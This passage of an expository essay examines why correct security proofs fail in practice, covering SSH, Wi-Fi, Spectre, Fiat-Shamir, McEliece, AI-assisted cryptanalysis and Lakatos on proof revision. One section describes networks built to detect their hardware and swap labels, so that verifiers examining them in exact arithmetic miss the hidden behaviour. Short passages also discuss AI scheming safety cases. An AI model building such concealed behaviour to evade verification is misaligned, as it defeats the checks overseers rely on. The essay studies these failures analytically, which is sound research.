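Each side counts packets and uses the count when checking tags, so that it can detect missing or reordered packets. The count starts before encryption and does not reset when encryption begins. In the Terrapin attack, an attacker inserts an extra message, of a type that SSH ignores, into the unencrypted opening exchange, which makes the client's count one too high. The attacker then deletes the first encrypted packet from the server, say number 3. The client already expects number 4, which arrives next, so it does not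 detect the deletion.

In *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) extended the model again to cover attackers who can influence the count. They considered attackers who see only encrypted traffic, attackers who also know the messages, and attackers who choose the messages. Only AES-GCM was secure against all three. ChaCha20-Poly1305 fails against even the weakest, although OpenSSH had made it the default in 2015 and it had been proved secure in 2016. Schwenk and colleagues also found a new attack on an older mode that the Terrapin researchers had classed as unaffected, but the attack works only if the attacker can choose the messages.

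### Wi-Fi and Spectre

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, and both derive a fresh encryption key in the process. Vanhoef recalls in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) that researchers had proved that this key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption protocol is secure. The proof about the key dated from 2005, and nobody had found an attack other than password guessing in more than a decade.

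Vanhoef's attack leaves the key secret. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, and the access point sends that message again if it gets no reply. An attacker who blocks the reply can therefore make the phone install the same key twice, and each installation resets the phone's packet counter. The phone encrypts a packet by XORing it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter. After the reset, the phone uses the same stream to encrypt two different packets. XORing the two encrypted packets cancels the stream, so anyone who can guess the contents of one packet can read the other.

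Both theorems are still true despite the attack. The encryption is secure as long as no counter value repeats under the same key, and the theorem about the exchange shows only that outsiders cannot learn the key. Neither proof covered the step where the phone installs the key. Researchers later built a formal model in which counters can repeat. The model reproduces the attack, and they proved that the attack fails once certain countermeasures are added.

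Processor verification had a similar gap. Engineers who verify a processor usually prove that its registers and memory end up with the values its instruction set specifies. An instruction set generally does not specify how long an instruction takes, and Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, exploits differences in that timing.

A processor can satisfy its correctness theorem and still leak secrets. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside a list before reading the entry there. A fast processor guesses that the position is valid and reads the entry before the check finishes, which may take it past the end of the list to a secret byte. If the next instruction uses that byte to choose which of 256 blocks of memory to load, the processor loads that block too. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, and every register holds the value that the instruction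 set requires. But the chosen block is still in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 blocks, and the fastest read reveals the byte.

### The random oracle model

The proofs for OAEP used the random oracle model, in which hash functions are ideal random functions. Such a function returns a fresh random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated, and nobody can learn anything about its values except by querying it. A real hash function, however, is a short public program that people can study, run and copy into other programs.

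In 1998 Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed that this difference can make a scheme insecure even though it was proved secure. Roughly, they described a signature scheme that reveals its private key to anyone who submits a program that computes the hash function. No such program exists for a random oracle, so the scheme is secure in the model, but with any real hash function the attacker can submit its published code. No sensible designer would build such a scheme, and cryptographers mostly kept using the model. Koblitz and Menezes still think the model has a better record than proofs that treat curve points as abstract group elements, as Lindell's proof did.

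Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published a less artificial example in 2025. They attacked a proof system, a method for convincing someone that a long computation produced a certain output without making them repeat it. Some blockchains use such systems to check large batches of transactions. In the original, interactive form, a verifier asks the prover random questions. In 1986, Fiat and Shamir showed how to replace the live verifier by having the prover hash everything sent so far to get each question. In the random oracle model, a cheating prover cannot know a question before committing to the material it tests.

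The attack works roughly as follows. Suppose a program outputs two numbers, y₀ and y₁, and the prover claims that both are zero. The verifier chooses a random r and checks that (1 − r)y₀ + r·y₁ = 0, again modulo a large prime. If the claim is false, at most one value of r satisfies the equation, so the check almost always fails when r is truly random. In the hashed version, r comes from a public function, so the attacker can write a program that computes r and then outputs y₀ = r and y₁ = r − 1. The left side is then (1 − r)r + r(r − 1), which is always zero, so the verifier accepts the false claim. If r is 5, for example, the outputs are 5 and 4, and the check gives −20 + 20 = 0.

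This result matters more than the 1998 example because the proof system was a standard one, studied for years and used in practice, and nobody had designed it to fail. The attack can be adapted to any choice of hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any program so that it computes the same function but lets an attacker produce an acceptable proof of any output they want. A user therefore could not rely on such a proof without also examining how the program was written.

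Experts disagree about how much this matters. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier finds the work exciting as theory but calls the situations it covers "still highly contrived" and does not expect practical breaks. The blog post *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls the models "bogus" and warns that they can inspire confidence in completely insecure schemes. Schneier has a point, since the attacker needs to supply the program as well as the proof, but that is not much of an obstacle on a blockchain where anyone may submit programs.

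### Verified neural networks

Machine-learning researchers also prove theorems about idealised systems. For example, programs called verifiers try to prove that an image classifier is robust around a given picture, meaning that every picture within a small distance of it gets the same label. The theorem is usually about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits.

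In 2020 Jia and Rinard found pictures that a network mislabelled when run, although a verifier had declared the network robust around them. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built networks that fooled a verifier by exploiting rounding in its calculations. More careful verifiers might prevent both problems. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity note that Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the network run at different precisions, and that some verifiers lack the weakness that Zombori and colleagues exploited.

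Szász and colleagues then showed that careful verifiers fail too. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. A computer working in single precision cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, so it rounds it to 2²⁴ and gets 0, though it gets the right answer if it subtracts before adding the 1. A malicious designer can use such sums to make a network detect the hardware and software it is running on, and swap its labels only on a particular setup. The verifier examines the network in exact arithmetic, where it never misbehaves. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested passed networks with such hidden behaviour.

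More precise verification does not help, because it describes the exact network more accurately, and the deployed network differs from the exact one. A proof about the deployed network would have to cover every order in which its hardware might add numbers, and on parallel hardware that order can change between runs. Szász and colleagues argue that covering every order is computationally much harder. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known bound, as a possible solution.

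How worrying this is depends on who built the network. Rounding normally changes an honestly trained network's outputs only slightly, so it matters mainly for inputs close to a boundary between labels. A developer who needs a car's steering angle to stay below ten degrees can prove that it stays below nine, which leaves a one-degree margin for rounding error. That margin doesn't protect against a saboteur who builds the network knowing what hardware the car will have.

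### Which omissions were foreseeable

Defenders of security proofs reply that these models were incomplete rather than mistaken. They argue that every model leaves something out, that the theorems are still true, and that researchers learn from each attack what to add. The history of SSH partly supports this reply. Paterson and Watson's model covered what the 2009 attack had exploited, and the 2026 model led its makers to an attack that the informal analysis had missed. But the reply does not explain why such failures keep happening, a question Ross Anderson and Nicholas Boucher have taken up.

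Calling a proof correct but about the wrong system or attacker fits the Wi-Fi and Spectre cases well, because those proofs covered less than their readers assumed. It is much less convincing for Bluetooth. Lindell presented the theorem as a result about Bluetooth version 2.1, but the proof was wrong about that system, because its protocol computes the six-digit number from different data than the real one does.

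For people deciding whether to rely on a system, it matters more whether anyone could have noticed the omission in time. A fair test is whether the missing fact and the reason it was dangerous were both public when the proof appeared. Both were public in Bluetooth's case. The standard stated which coordinates entered the calculation, cryptographers had published attacks with off-curve points in 2000, and a patent filed in 2008 explained how such points could break this pairing method.

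The SSH proof of 2002 is not much better. The encrypted length field was in the specification, and Bellare and his coauthors had recognised that decryption could fail in several ways. In 2001, Manger had attacked a version of RSA-OAEP by observing how and when the receiver rejected altered messages. The SSH standard also specifies that the packet count behind Terrapin never resets. The Wi-Fi standard provided for repeated messages, and cryptographers knew that reusing a counter value was dangerous.

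Spectre is a harder case. Kocher published timing attacks on cryptographic software in 1996, when mainstream processors were already executing instructions before knowing whether they would be needed. Specialists, including Kocher, still took about two decades to see that the two together made an attack possible. Koblitz and Menezes trace attacks through physical leaks of this sort back to at least the 1940s, so leaving timing out of the model was a known risk, even if nobody could have named the particular leak. Closing one leak can also open another. Programmers sometimes add dummy steps so that timing and power use do not depend on the key, but an attacker who can cause faults in the device may recognise the dummy steps, because a fault there leaves the output unchanged.

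A reviewer could have compared the protocol in Lindell's proof with the Bluetooth standard formula by formula, and would have found the missing y-coordinate without inventing an attack. This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because almost any detail in the specification might matter, and it now runs to more than 3,000 pages. The comparison also needs a written description of the real system. Google DeepMind's scheming case did not specify whether "the model" included its tools and memory, so its reviewers had no fixed system to compare the argument with. For an untried AI design, the gap between the argument and the real system may be wider still, particularly if the argument assumes that the true theory of the world is among those the system considers.

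## Correct proofs that guarantee too little

A security proof can be correct and describe the right system and attacker, yet rule out no practical attack. This can happen when the security reduction turns an attack into a much slower solver for the underlying problem, because that problem can then be hard even though the attack is fast.

### Tightness

Suppose a reduction turns any attack that takes T steps into a way to solve a hard problem in L·T steps. If solving the problem takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps, the attack takes at least 2¹²⁸/L. Cryptographers call the reduction tight if L is small. For Rabin's reduction, L is about 2, so an attack takes at least about 2¹²⁷ steps. The guarantee falls to 2⁸⁸ steps if L is 2⁴⁰, and to one step if L is 2¹²⁸.

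Attacks and solvers may also succeed only some of the time. Suppose the attack takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the solver takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. Koblitz and Menezes therefore define the tightness gap as T′ε/(Tε′).

Full Domain Hash, a simple signature scheme, shows where such a loss comes from. The signer hashes the message and then uses a private key to reverse a trapdoor permutation f on the result. To prove the scheme secure, Bellare and Rogaway showed how to turn a forger into a solver that reverses f on a given number y. The solver answers the forger's hash queries itself. It guesses which of the queried messages the forger will forge a signature for, and gives y as the hash of that message. If the forger makes q hash queries, the guess is right about once in q attempts, so L is about q.

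An attacker can compute hashes privately, so q might be 2⁶⁰. If the underlying problem has hardness 2¹²⁸, the proof then guarantees only 2⁶⁸. Coron later found a proof for the RSA version in which L is about the number of signatures the attacker obtains from the real signer. If that number is 2³⁰, the guarantee for the same scheme rises to 2⁹⁸.

Most classic definitions of security cover only a single user, so a proof based on one can also overstate the security of a system with many users. An attacker who needs to break only one of n accounts, no matter which, often has about n times the chance of success for roughly the same work. With a billion users, that reduces the guaranteed security by about 30 bits.

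Like an error in a proof, a large gap does not show that a system is weak, since someone may still find a tighter proof. As with errors, Koblitz and Menezes advise taking the gap seriously until someone has ruled out an attack at the sizes people use.

### Guarantees below one step

The Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces bits meant to look random. It starts from a secret number, squares it repeatedly modulo a product n of two large primes, and outputs the last few bits of each result. With n = 77 and a starting number of 3, the results are 9, 4, 16 and 25, so outputting only the last bit of each gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Outputting more bits per squaring is faster but gives an attacker more information.

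Theorists proved that, if factoring is hard, the generator can safely output O(log log n) bits per squaring. The O means "up to some constant multiple, once n is large enough", without specifying the constant or how large n must be. Some authors took the constant to be one. For a 768-bit n, log₂ log₂ n is about 9.6, so they concluded that nine bits were safe.

Koblitz and Menezes put the same values into the best theorems that state their constants. One theorem then guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time is below a huge negative number. The bound can be negative because it subtracts the reduction's own running time, which may exceed everything else. The other theorem covered only attackers limited to a tiny fraction of one step, 2 to a large negative power. Both theorems are true, but at this size neither rules out any attacker.

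QUAD, a cipher presented at Eurocrypt in 2006, had a loose security proof, which assumed that systems of quadratic equations are hard to solve. Its designers gave speeds for three sets of parameters. Yang and colleagues broke the cipher for one set and the underlying problem for another, and showed that for the remaining set the proof guaranteed nothing.

Koblitz and Menezes also discuss tightness in lattice-based cryptography, the basis of the main post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding the shortest step between two of its points seems to be hard. Some theorems show that breaking randomly chosen instances of a related problem is as hard as solving the hardest instances of a lattice problem, up to a polynomial loss. In dimension n = 1,024, a loss of n¹² would be a factor of 2¹²⁰. Designers mostly choose key sizes by estimating how much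 computation the best known attacks would need, so the stated security levels do not come from those theorems.

### The HMAC dispute

HMAC is a widely used method of computing an anti-tampering tag from a message and a shared secret key. HMAC and its close relative NMAC repeatedly apply a compression function f, which combines a c-bit value with the next block of the message. In 2006 Bellare published a new proof that if nobody can distinguish f with a hidden key from a random function, then nobody can distinguish NMAC from one either.

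For q messages of r blocks each, the theorem limits an attacker's advantage against NMAC to roughly q²·r·δ, where δ is the best advantage against f in about the time it takes to process one message. Bellare assumed that guessing keys is the best general attack on f. Under that assumption, δ is about r/2^c, because an attacker can try about r of the 2^c keys in the time allowed. The limit then stays below one until q reaches about 2^(c/2)/r.

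In 2012 Koblitz and Menezes objected that the solver in Bellare's proof has built into it the pair of messages that maximises a certain probability. Such a pair exists, because there are only finitely many pairs, but nobody has a feasible way to find it. If the proof may use an algorithm that exists mathematically but that nobody can write down, then the assumption about f has to hold against such algorithms too, and some of them do much better than key guessing.

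Take one bit of f's output. For any given block, about half of the keys make that bit 1, but the split is rarely exact, and for some block y₀ it is the most lopsided. An algorithm with y₀ built in asks for the function's value at y₀ and guesses "f" if the bit is 1. Its advantage is at least around 2^(−c/2), whereas a single key guess gives 2^(−c). With this value of δ, the guarantee falls to at most 2^(c/4)/√r messages. For messages of 2²⁰ blocks, the figures are:

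| Hash function | c | Bellare's reading | Koblitz and Menezes's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 | 2⁴⁴ messages | At most 2²² messages |
| SHA-1 | 160 | 2⁶⁰ messages | At most 2³⁰ messages |

Bellare answered in an email that a framework with exact numbers is "inherently non-uniform", meaning that it allows such built-in advice. Many theorists consider this a strength because the theorem then covers attackers more powerful than any real one. Koblitz and Menezes reply that this strengthens the theorem's assumption as well as its conclusion. The theorem requires that no good algorithm for attacking f exists, but years of failed attacks are evidence only that people cannot find one.

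Koblitz and Menezes have the better argument about the numbers. If the framework is non-uniform, as Bellare says, then δ has to cover the algorithm with y₀ built in, and the figure of 2⁴⁴ came from misreading a correct theorem. But they did not find an attack on NMAC. For MD5, the theorem guarantees NMAC's security only up to four million messages, and the real limit may be far higher.

### Assumptions that broke

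Even a tight reduction shows only that a scheme is as secure as its underlying problem is hard. Koblitz and Menezes list eleven cases in which researchers relied on a new or unusual problem whose difficulty turned out to be doubtful or much lower than claimed. One encryption scheme was claimed to have at least 80 bits of security, but Albrecht and colleagues recovered its private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another. Other researchers refuted all four versions of an assumption behind multilinear maps, a tool cryptographers had used to build many ambitious protocols.

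One explanation is that few people want to attack a problem that matters only to one proof. If someone does so successfully, the designers can point out that the scheme is unbroken and publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption. Goldwasser and Kalai warned that this could end with cryptographers simply assuming that the scheme is secure.

Better-studied assumptions fail too. SIKE was a candidate for the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Its security depended on a secret isogeny, a kind of map between two elliptic curves, being hard to find. SIKE's public keys also revealed where the secret map sends certain points, because the two parties needed this information to compute the same key. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 to show that the map could be recovered from this information. According to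 AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), the attack took an hour on a standard PC. Variants of the isogeny problem had already been broken in 2019 and 2021, but the original had seemed safer.

In 2025, Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, and separately Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen, disproved the strongest versions of the "proximity gap" conjectures about error-correcting codes. In many of the proof systems that blockchains use, the prover encodes the computation as a long string and the verifier inspects a few random positions. If the string is four times as long as the data it encodes, researchers had proved that each inspection misses a cheating prover with a probability of about one half. Under the conjectures, that probability would be about one quarter, so a verifier who wanted 128 bits of security could inspect 64 positions rather than 128. The disproofs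 did not give cheating provers a practical attack, but designers who had relied on the conjectures to inspect fewer positions lost their justification for doing so.

### McEliece and the part AI played

McEliece, published in 1978, is the oldest public-key encryption scheme that is still a candidate for post-quantum use. The public key describes an error-correcting code. The sender encodes a message and adds errors, which the private key's owner can remove because they know the code's hidden structure. To everyone else the code looks random, and removing errors from a random code is very slow.

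The modern version has unusually tight proofs. According to a slide by the Classic McEliece team (2024), only three things could go wrong: a disaster involving the hash function, a mistake in the reductions, or a better attack on the original scheme. Bernstein (2024) wrote on the team's behalf, in *Structural analysis of McEliece asymptotically better than generic decoding*, that confidence that there is no better attack rests on the long public record of failed attempts to break the system.

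In August 2026, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues proved in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* that an algorithm can tell a McEliece public key from a random code in n^O(log n) steps, a number that grows far more slowly than for earlier attacks. In *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*, Ivezic (2026) reports their estimates of 2¹¹⁴ to 2¹²⁴ operations, depending on the key size, compared with 2¹⁵¹ to 2²⁸⁷ for decoding without using the key's structure. The algorithm would need at least 13 exabytes of storage. It only recognises the structure, which the Classic McEliece team had never claimed was impossible. A second algorithm recovers messages, but one of its steps is unproved and it would need far more computation than is feasible.

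Follow-up work turned to finding the private key. Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, estimated how many bit operations this would take for every proposed key size. The table compares these estimates with the number of logic gates NIST uses as the reference for each security category.

| Parameter set | NIST reference, log₂ | Estimated key recovery, log₂ |
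|---|---|---|
| mceliece348864 | 143 | 126.8 |
| mceliece460896 | 207 | 145.2 |
| mceliece6688128 | 272 | 137.5 |
| mceliece6960119 | 272 | 136.7 |
| mceliece8192128 | 272 | 137.5 |

If the estimates hold, the three largest parameter sets fall short by a factor of more than 2¹³⁰ and take less computation to break than the middle one. The estimates depend on an assumption about how much of the key certain tests reveal, and they leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory. Nobody can carry out the attack in practice. *Classic McEliece* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Germany's security agency, the BSI, had recommended the scheme since 2020 but now advises against new deployments.

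Arguments for attacks have the same weaknesses as arguments for security. Another key-recovery proposal from that August relied on the assumption that each further test would yield independent equations. Apon (2026) showed in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* that the later tests add almost nothing new. If a condition stated in the paper holds, the attack would take more than 2¹⁵⁰⁰ operations against the largest keys.

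By Ivezic's account of the disclosure in the August paper, Ghoshal and colleagues reached their main results by trial and error, without AI, after failing to build a tool for private database searches. They then used OpenAI's Codex to check the results, improve the attack's efficiency, draft some of the proofs and write the code for the experiments.

AI had a larger part in an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how one of the company's researchers worked with the model Claude Mythos Preview to develop a much faster key-recovery attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says that HAWK is based on the module lattice isomorphism problem, which is, roughly, the problem of deciding whether two descriptions belong to the same lattice.

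### What the two sides claim

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) called the claims in Koblitz and Menezes's first paper on the subject "utterly wrong" and the paper's attitude reactionary. Most engineers can rely on experience of normal conditions, but an attacker chooses the conditions after the designer has finished. The designer's intuition is therefore least reliable where it matters most, but a valid inference holds against every attacker the definition covers.

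Goldreich also argues that proofs from assumptions do more than move the problem elsewhere, because people can judge a simple assumption better than a complicated system. The example is zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Such proofs exist for hard problems if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most people find that assumption plausible, even though intuition suggests that no hard problem could have a zero-knowledge proof.

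Jonathan Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject cryptographers' proofs for falling short of the standards of pure mathematics, and Koblitz and Menezes quote the remark approvingly. Ivan Damgård argued more mildly in 2007 that theorists and practitioners both often misunderstand what security theorems mean for real applications.

Wikström (2019), who had implemented a provably secure system for elections in Israel, Spain, Norway and Estonia, defends proofs in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*. Wikström argues that the method is sound if its users choose assumptions carefully, and that reductions in applied work should be exact rather than asymptotic, which concedes much of the complaint about tightness.

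Wikström raises a different difficulty. Suppose someone convincingly announces that they have broken one of five equally trusted assumptions, without saying which. If each had a 1% chance of being broken before, each now has at least a 20% chance, although four of the five may be sound. Something similar happened in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*), so outsiders have to take account of results they cannot examine.

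Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument" to "proof" because people tend to accept a theorem but feel free to question an argument. They trust cryptosystems that use elliptic curves defined over prime fields because researchers have studied possible attacks on them for three decades.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Goldreich also dislikes the phrase "provable security", and the preference for simple assumptions counts against most of the contrived ones on Koblitz and Menezes's list. They differ most over what to do when a proof and engineering judgement conflict. Koblitz and Menezes will sometimes choose a simple protocol with a weaker proof over a complicated one with a stronger proof. Goldreich thinks preferring intuition to rigorous analysis is dangerous in any field where somebody is trying to cause harm.

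### Do proofs show where to look?

The defenders' best practical claim is that a proof shows people where to search for weaknesses. The McEliece case supports this. The team named three places where something could go wrong, and the new work concerns one of them, the original scheme. Anyone who trusted the list could have ignored everything else and studied the structure of the codes.

But the list omits anything the definition leaves out. A reviewer following the 2002 proof for SSH would have checked the block cipher and the tag, but the attack used the packet length. A proof can also lead a designer to remove a protection. Krawczyk designed HMQV as a variant of MQV, a method for agreeing on keys, and left out a check on public keys because the proof did not seem to need it. The check was meant to stop a known attack. The proof had flaws, and some versions of HMQV were vulnerable to that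 attack.

The search for better proofs has had a similar effect on protocols based on pairings, a special operation on elliptic curves. Some designers altered these protocols to avoid the random oracle model. The feature that made the new proofs possible also lets an attacker exploit faults induced in the pairing computation. Koblitz and Menezes report that the altered protocols are essentially the only ones of their type known to be directly vulnerable to this attack.

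Goldreich also claims that systems without firm foundations get broken, usually sooner rather than later. The flaw in Zcash fits this claim, since its designers had modified a proved system without proving the new version secure. But AES, the cipher that encrypts much of the world's data, has no reduction to a recognised hard problem, and it has been a standard since 2001 without a practical break of the full cipher.

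Individual cases cannot settle this, and Goldreich's essay appeals to experience without giving failure counts. Leading conferences have long tended to reject new protocols that lack a proof, so a disproportionate share of unproved systems may come from less expert designers. The failures of those systems would then partly reflect their designers' skill. A fair comparison would need failure rates for whole groups of cryptosystems by similarly skilled designers. The claim that proofs direct attention is better supported, as long as people also look for problems the definition doesn't cover.

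### Inserting the real values

An empty guarantee is a correct theorem whose conclusion is too weak to matter at the sizes used in practice. A reader can check for one by taking the most demanding attack a real opponent could carry out, working out how long the solver built from that attack would take, and comparing that with the time the best known method needs to solve the same problem.

Suppose the opponent can take 2⁸⁰ steps and the best known method for solving the underlying problem needs 2¹²⁸. If the loss L is 2²⁰, the attack would yield a solver that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far fewer than the known method, so the theorem gives good reason to think that no such attack exists. If L is 2⁶⁰, the solver would take 2¹⁴⁰ steps, which is slower than the known method, so the attack could exist even if no faster method does. When a theorem states its loss only as "polynomial" or in big-O notation,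 nobody can do this calculation, and the theorem guarantees nothing at any particular size.

The same check works on alarming results. In late November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on the lattice-based standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An internal version of Claude found the attack, which in theory improves on earlier ones. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that a panel of cryptographers put in the real key sizes and found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to break even the weakest versions.

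Safety theorems about AI usually put an upper limit on a probability. One example is the bound offered for Scientist AI, a proposed design that would make predictions without pursuing goals. Suppose a developer proves that each action of a system has at most a 10⁻¹² chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a billion actions a year, the chances add up to at most 10⁻³, which is 10,000 times the yearly limit of 10⁻⁷ that Buhl and colleagues gave as a sample objective. Over 10¹³ actions the bound is 10, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

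## How proofs are revised: Lakatos and later studies

When someone finds a counterexample to a proved claim, its supporters have to decide whether to drop the claim, repair it or explain the counterexample away. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, follows one theorem about solid shapes through more than a century of such decisions. The essay is a dialogue in which a teacher and his advanced pupils cover decades of mathematical discoveries in a few lessons, with the real history given in footnotes.

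### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Euler noticed a pattern in the numbers of corners (vertices, V), edges (E) and faces (F): V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler checked prisms, pyramids and other solids, and the formula held each time.

Cauchy published a proof in 1811. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and its surface is thin rubber.

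1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat without tearing it. Only the number of faces has changed, so V − E + F should now be 1. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. The cube needs five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex. The total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the total was 1 throughout and the formula holds for the original solid.

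Lhuilier published counterexamples within about two years of Cauchy's proof, but many mathematicians thought the proof had settled the question. De Jonquières wrote in 1890 that after Cauchy's proof "all indecision should have disappeared".

One of them is a picture frame made of four bars that meet at slanted joints. The front and back each have four outer and four inner corners, which makes 16 vertices. Each bar has a front, a back, an outer and an inner face, which makes 16 faces. There are 12 edges on the front, 12 on the back and 8 between them, so V − E + F = 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

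Cauchy's first step fails for the frame. An inflated cube would become a ball, which you can flatten after cutting out a piece. An inflated frame would become a tyre, which you cannot flatten that way. Cauchy had assumed, without saying so, that every polyhedron can be flattened once a face is removed. Lakatos calls an unstated premise like this a hidden lemma. According to Lakatos, Becker was the first to point out this one, in 1869, although the counterexample had been in print for more than 50 years.

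### Counterexamples to a step and to the theorem

Lakatos calls a counterexample "local" if it refutes a step of a proof and "global" if it refutes the theorem itself. A counterexample can be both, as the picture frame is.

One pupil finds a counterexample that refutes only a step of the proof. Removing a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube takes away a face but no edges or vertices, contrary to the third step. The cube still satisfies Euler's formula, so only the proof needs repair. The teacher restricts the step to triangles on the boundary. The pupil then removes boundary triangles in an order that splits the network in two, which changes the total. The teacher now claims only that some suitable order exists, which needs its own proof.

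The opposite case is a cylinder, if you allow it to count as a polyhedron. It has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, so its total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Yet it seems to satisfy the steps as stated. You can remove the base and flatten the rest. The requirement that every diagonal divide a face also holds, because without vertices there are no diagonals. The philosopher Gregory Currie explains that if every stated premise is true of an example and the conclusion is false, the proof must depend on an unstated premise. In a safety case, the equivalent would be an accident that happened although every listed condition held, which would show that the list was incomplete.

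### Four responses to a counterexample

Surrender means giving up the claim. Monster-barring means redefining a term so that the counterexample no longer counts. De Jonquières, for example, proposed that for a solid to be a true polyhedron, every point in space must lie on some plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. Any plane through the hole in a picture frame produces two separate polygons, so this definition excludes the frame. Baltzer suggested keeping the name "polyhedron" for solids that satisfy Euler's formula, which would make the theorem true by definition and therefore pointless.

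In exception-barring, mathematicians accept the counterexample and narrow the claim to exclude it. They might list the known exceptions or restrict the claim to a class of solids that seems safe, such as convex ones, which have no dents or holes. In lemma incorporation, they look for the step of the proof that failed and make its premise a condition of the theorem.

| Response | Claim after the picture frame | What a reader learns |
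|---|---|---|
| Surrender | None | The formula is not universal |
| Monster-barring | All polyhedra satisfy the formula, with "polyhedron" redefined | Little, because the restriction is in the definition |
| Exception-barring | All polyhedra without tunnels, or all convex polyhedra, satisfy it | Where it has failed, or where it seems safe |
| Lemma incorporation | All polyhedra that flatten after losing a face satisfy it | Which property the proof needs |

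Lemma incorporation produces the most informative claim. A list of exceptions covers only those that people have already found. Lhuilier's list missed two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 instead of 2, and Hessel noticed them about 20 years later. Restricting the theorem to convex solids rules out too much. It excludes an L-shaped block, which satisfies the formula with 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces. Lemma incorporation adds the condition from Cauchy's proof to the theorem, so a reader can test a solid that nobody had considered before.

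The new theorem can still be false. A small cube sitting on the middle of a larger one can be flattened once a face is removed, but its vertices minus edges plus faces equal 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 instead of 2. Cauchy's second step requires each diagonal to cut its face in two. The exposed top of the larger cube is a ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge does not do this. One pupil suggests restricting the theorem to solids with triangular faces, which would exclude even the cube. The teacher instead adds the condition the proof uses, that every diagonal must divide its face into two pieces.

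An added condition is useful only if it comes from the proof. One pupil points out that requiring at least 17 edges would exclude the cylinder, but no step of the proof depends on having 17 edges. Monster-barring can also improve a claim, because arguing over a definition may make a vague term precise. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) notes that a monster-barrer, unlike an exception-barrer, denies that the counterexample is one at all. Readers who see only the unchanged wording may therefore not realise that the claim now covers fewer cases.

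In the book version of *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos also examines a theorem that Cauchy published in 1821. It states that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite value at every point, their sum is continuous too. A simple counterexample for x between 0 and 1 is the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + …, whose first n terms add up to xⁿ. As n grows, xⁿ approaches 0 for every x below 1 but stays at 1 when x is 1, so the sum jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1.

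Abel responded to counterexamples in 1826 by restricting the theorem to a safe class of series. Seidel went back to the proof in 1847 and found the hidden lemma that, for any given accuracy, the same number of terms must be enough for every x. In the example, bringing xⁿ below 0.1 takes 22 terms at x = 0.9, 230 at 0.99 and 2,302 at 0.999, and no number is enough for all x below 1. Mathematicians call Seidel's condition uniform convergence and still use it.

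Cryptographers repaired the OAEP proof in much the same way, by adding an assumption about f that holds for RSA. AI developers can also monster-bar, especially if they leave important terms vague. If a developer claims in a safety case that a model cannot cause "severe harm" but never defines the term, the developer can decide after an incident that the harm was not severe. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case made this harder by proposing thresholds in dollars and casualties.

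### Watching mathematicians at work

Lakatos chose the historical cases and rearranged them, so the essay cannot show how common each response is. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) uses written records of mathematicians working together online. One set of records comes from Mini-Polymath 3, a public attempt on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog in July 2011 to solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

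The problem starts with a finite set of points, no three of them on one line. A line through one point rotates clockwise until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on for ever. Contestants had to show that some starting position makes the line use every point as a pivot infinitely often. By Martin and Pease's count, 27 people solved it in 74 minutes with 174 comments. They sorted the comments by main activity:

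| Type of comment | Share |
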